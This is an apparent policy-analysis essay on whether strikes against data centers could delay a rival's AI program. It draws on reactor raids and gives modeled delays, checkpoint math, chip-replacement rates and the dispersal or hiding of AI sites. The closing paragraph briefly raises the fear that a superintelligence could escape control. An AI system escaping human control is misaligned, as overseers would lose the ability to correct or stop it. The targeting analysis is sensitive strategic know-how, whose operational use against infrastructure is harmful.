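In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both countries, but spying, cyberattacks and even bombing did not halt AI development in any of the exercises. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the result of any such game depends on what its designers and players assume.

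### What depends on the building

Without their reactors, neither Iraq nor Syria could make plutonium in quantity. An AI program depends on several things, most of which are not confined to one building.

| What the program needs | What bombing a data center destroys | What the developer may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Those in the building | Chips at other sites or on order |
| Power and cooling equipment | Most of what is on the site | The grid connection, if the lines and substation survive |
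| Staff | Anyone working there at the time | Most of its researchers, who work elsewhere |
| Model weights | Copies kept only there | Copies and checkpoints at other sites |
| Methods and training data | Very little | Code, data sets and what the staff know |

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nobody can currently prevent sabotage or a missile strike by a well-resourced state, and that either could plausibly halt work at a given data center almost immediately. That is probably right about the data center, but whether the program would also stop depends on the factor in the last column of the table.

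A factory that makes advanced chips may be the closest equivalent to the reactor. Few exist, and the most important are in Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. MIRI suggests that states set their red lines at chip production, or at the gathering of chips in data centers, because these are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But a Taiwanese factory supplies much of the world, probably including the attacker's own AI companies. Destroying it would leave every installed chip working, so the attacker would have to act early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

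Delaying a strike carries different risks for a reactor and a data center. A reactor becomes more dangerous to bomb after start-up, but the plutonium stays in its fuel until the operators remove it. A data center is no more hazardous to its neighbors at the end of a training run than at the start, but the trained model can be copied elsewhere almost immediately. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could send to another site in under half an hour. A checkpoint from which training can resume may be several times larger, but sending it would still take only hours.

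Security measures can weaken this protection. A government worried about theft might keep every copy of the weights in one sealed building, where a single bomb could destroy the model as well as the chips. A spare copy in a guarded vault some distance away would preserve the model at little cost, so an attacker should assume that a well-run project has one.

Bombing a data center after the model is finished can still limit how much a state uses it, because a state with the weights but few chips has to run fewer copies or run them more slowly. This matters much more if the danger comes from thousands of copies doing research at once than if one copy is enough to design a weapon.

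### A training run hit on day 60

Suppose a developer plans a 100-day training run spread over several sites, and an attack on day 60 leaves it with 40 percent of its computing power. If it has an up-to-date checkpoint elsewhere, the remaining 40 days of work take 100 days, and the run ends 60 days late, on day 160. Without a checkpoint, the developer must start again. The full 100 days of work then take 250 days, and the run ends 210 days late, on day 310.

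If a training run of T days is hit on day h, the last surviving checkpoint dates from day c, and a share s of the computing power remains, the delay is h + (T − c)/s − T days. The table gives the delay for other dates and for a heavier attack.

| Day of the attack | 40% survives, with checkpoint | 40% survives, no checkpoint | 10% survives, with checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 135 days | 160 days | 810 days |
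| 60 | 60 days | 210 days | 360 days |
| 95 | 7.5 days | 245 days | 45 days |

Waiting reduces what an attack achieves if the developer has an up-to-date checkpoint, and increases it if the developer does not. An attacker that does not know what backups exist therefore cannot tell whether an attack on day 95 would delay the developer by a week or by eight months.

The example leaves out some things that would lengthen the delay. The surviving sites might have different chips or slow connections between them, and the engineers would need time to reorganize the work. The example also leaves out the developer's best response, finding more chips. If the developer with a checkpoint returned to full power 30 days after the attack, it would finish on day 118, only 18 days late.

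### How quickly computing power comes back

For American companies, the chips might be the easiest part to replace. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Broadcom would take about eight weeks to match the roughly 1.2 million in Colossus 2, the largest AI data center. But those chips already have buyers, since demand exceeds supply. A government could order those buyers to wait, though a developer used to Nvidia's chips would still have to adapt its software.

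China would probably find chips harder to replace. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate arrived evenly between the start of American export controls in late 2022 and the end of 2025, smugglers brought in a little over 200,000 a year. At that rate, smuggling alone would take a little over a year to replace the 236,000 at Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei. Legal imports and Chinese factories would shorten the wait, but much closer scrutiny of the smugglers' suppliers might lengthen it.

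Buildings take longer to replace. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) reports that builders can usually put up the shell of a very large data center in 18 to 24 months, but that delays in connecting to the grid stretch the whole project to four to six years in major markets. A company rebuilding on a bombed site might keep its grid connection and avoid much of that wait. It could also put replacement chips in a nearly finished building elsewhere.

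Shortages of electrical equipment could also hold up repairs. Many critical parts are on back order for years, and some come mainly from China. Gladstone expects China to delay shipments if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. China could therefore prolong the effect of an attack on an American site without attacking again.

An attack on existing chips loses much of its effect if new ones keep arriving. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Suppose a country's capacity is growing at that rate and an attack destroys 90 percent of it without interrupting deliveries. The country would regain its old capacity in about eight months. After a year it would have 1.7 times its pre-attack capacity instead of 2.6 times, and would be about five months behind schedule. This assumes that it has somewhere to install the new chips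 and that investors or the government keep paying for them.

Better methods would also help, because they reduce the computing needed to train an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this requirement falls tenfold every year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Parshall's figure of 3 is within that range. If computing power drops to a share s of its old level and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the improvement makes up for the drop in ln(1/s)/ln(g) years.

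| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to make up for losing 60% of chips | Time to make up for losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 months | 40 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 25 months |
| 10 times | 5 months | 12 months |
| 50 times | 3 months | 7 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher rate. But this rate measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing level of capability falls, and copying a known success is easier than advancing the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, which is close to the middle rows of the table.

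All of these times may be too short for a developer that has just lost its chips. The largest past advances in methods took a lot of computing to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Some also work better at a larger scale. In one set of experiments it describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A developer with fewer chips would therefore make fewer advances and gain less from the ones it already had. But much of the measured progress seems to come from better training data, which a developer can back up as easily as model weights.

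### If every copy were lost

A developer that lost every copy of its weights in an attack could still download an open-weight model, one whose weights its maker has published. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI safety institute. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions, which are harder for developers to prepare their models for.

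No air force could destroy every copy of a model that people around the world have downloaded. In the worked example, a developer without a checkpoint finishes 210 days (about seven months) late. By then it might do better to build on the latest open-weight model than to continue its own run. Iraq and Syria had no such option, because a reactor can't be copied and shared the way model weights can.

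This limits the damage only for capabilities close to those already public. The gap is measured against released closed models, and a secret project might be well ahead of them. An attack that destroyed the only copies of a secret project's model could set its owner back by much more than four months.

### Published estimates of the delay

Estimates of how long sabotage would delay a program differ partly because they assume different attacks. Gladstone's estimate of six months to a year is for one data center, and the company that uses it could probably move some of the work elsewhere. Delaney gives 25 percent odds of a delay of at least six months, and thinks a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years. The explosion would wreck electronics over a wide area, but it would also be an act of nuclear war.

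Modeling of attacks on American and Chinese computing power suggests they would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years at best. In the model, destroying existing chips achieves little if factories keep making more. Destroying the factories as well works much better, but the benefit shrinks as superintelligence gets closer, because the developer will already have most of the chips it needs. No modeled attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. These results depend on assumed growth rates and on a government that keeps racing no matter what. The delay could be much longer if an attack frightened investors or persuaded leaders to stop.

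### How a struck state might respond

After the Osirak raid, Iraq tried harder to get a bomb and hid its work better. An attack on a data center could likewise turn a commercial AI project into a national one. If the United States struck a data center in China, Chinese officials who doubted that language models could lead to superintelligence would learn that Washington believed it strongly enough to risk war.

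Nationalization after an attack could even leave the leading project with more chips than it had before. Suppose the leading developer uses 25 percent of a country's AI chips for research and training, while the rest serve customers and smaller companies. An attack destroys 60 percent of the country's chips, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of the survivors. The developer now has 36 percent of the original total, or 44 percent more than it had before. A government at peace would hesitate to do this because businesses and the public would lose services they relied on, but a government that had just been bombed might not.

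Syria is the best counterexample, since it apparently never tried to replace al-Kibar. But Syria depended on North Korean help, whereas the United States and China both have many engineers who know how to train large models. Most of them would survive the bombing of a data center and keep working.

A struck state would also have good reasons to disperse and hide its AI work. Delaney mentions hardened underground data centers and training spread over many sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse, harden and defend parts of its AI infrastructure before any attack, so that nobody expects a first strike to work. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience to deter conflict.

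MAIM remains stable only while each state can see and sabotage the other's projects, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think states probably can do this today, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting a rival government in. Two governments might accept this as part of a bargain, but a government that had just lost its data centers would be unlikely to leave the next ones exposed.

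Outsiders would lose less visibility than they did in Iraq, because they could still recognize and count large data centers in satellite images. But they would lose company announcements, published research and what employees say when they change jobs. These are the best sources on what the buildings are for, which was already the weakest part of the evidence.

### Could repeated strikes hold a program down?

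Supporters of sabotage can answer that a frontier program is too big to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the data centers it needs are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Protecting them would also take time and money that a developer would otherwise spend on staying competitive. An attacker could therefore wait for new sites to appear and bomb those too.

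This is a strong argument about the size of a hidden program. Parshall's network of small sites would have roughly a sixtieth of Colossus 2's capacity. It would need about 1.8 years to match what Colossus 2 can do today if methods improved tenfold a year, and about 3.7 years if they improved threefold a year. It would probably take longer, because it would have so little computing power for research.

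Carrying out the attacks is harder. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit only a few dozen of the largest sites, which hold much of the computing power, but it would have to strike again whenever new ones opened. The United States and Israel have struggled to keep up repeated attacks on Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and far weaker defenses.

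Whether a few years of delay would justify a strike depends on what the attacker wants. If it wants to stay ahead, it can continue its own program while its rival is confined to small hidden sites, and its lead will grow. If it fears that any superintelligence, including its own, could escape control, it would have to stop its own work too and use the time to negotiate a verified limit on both sides. That limit would require inspections in a country it had just bombed, whose surviving program depended on staying hidden.
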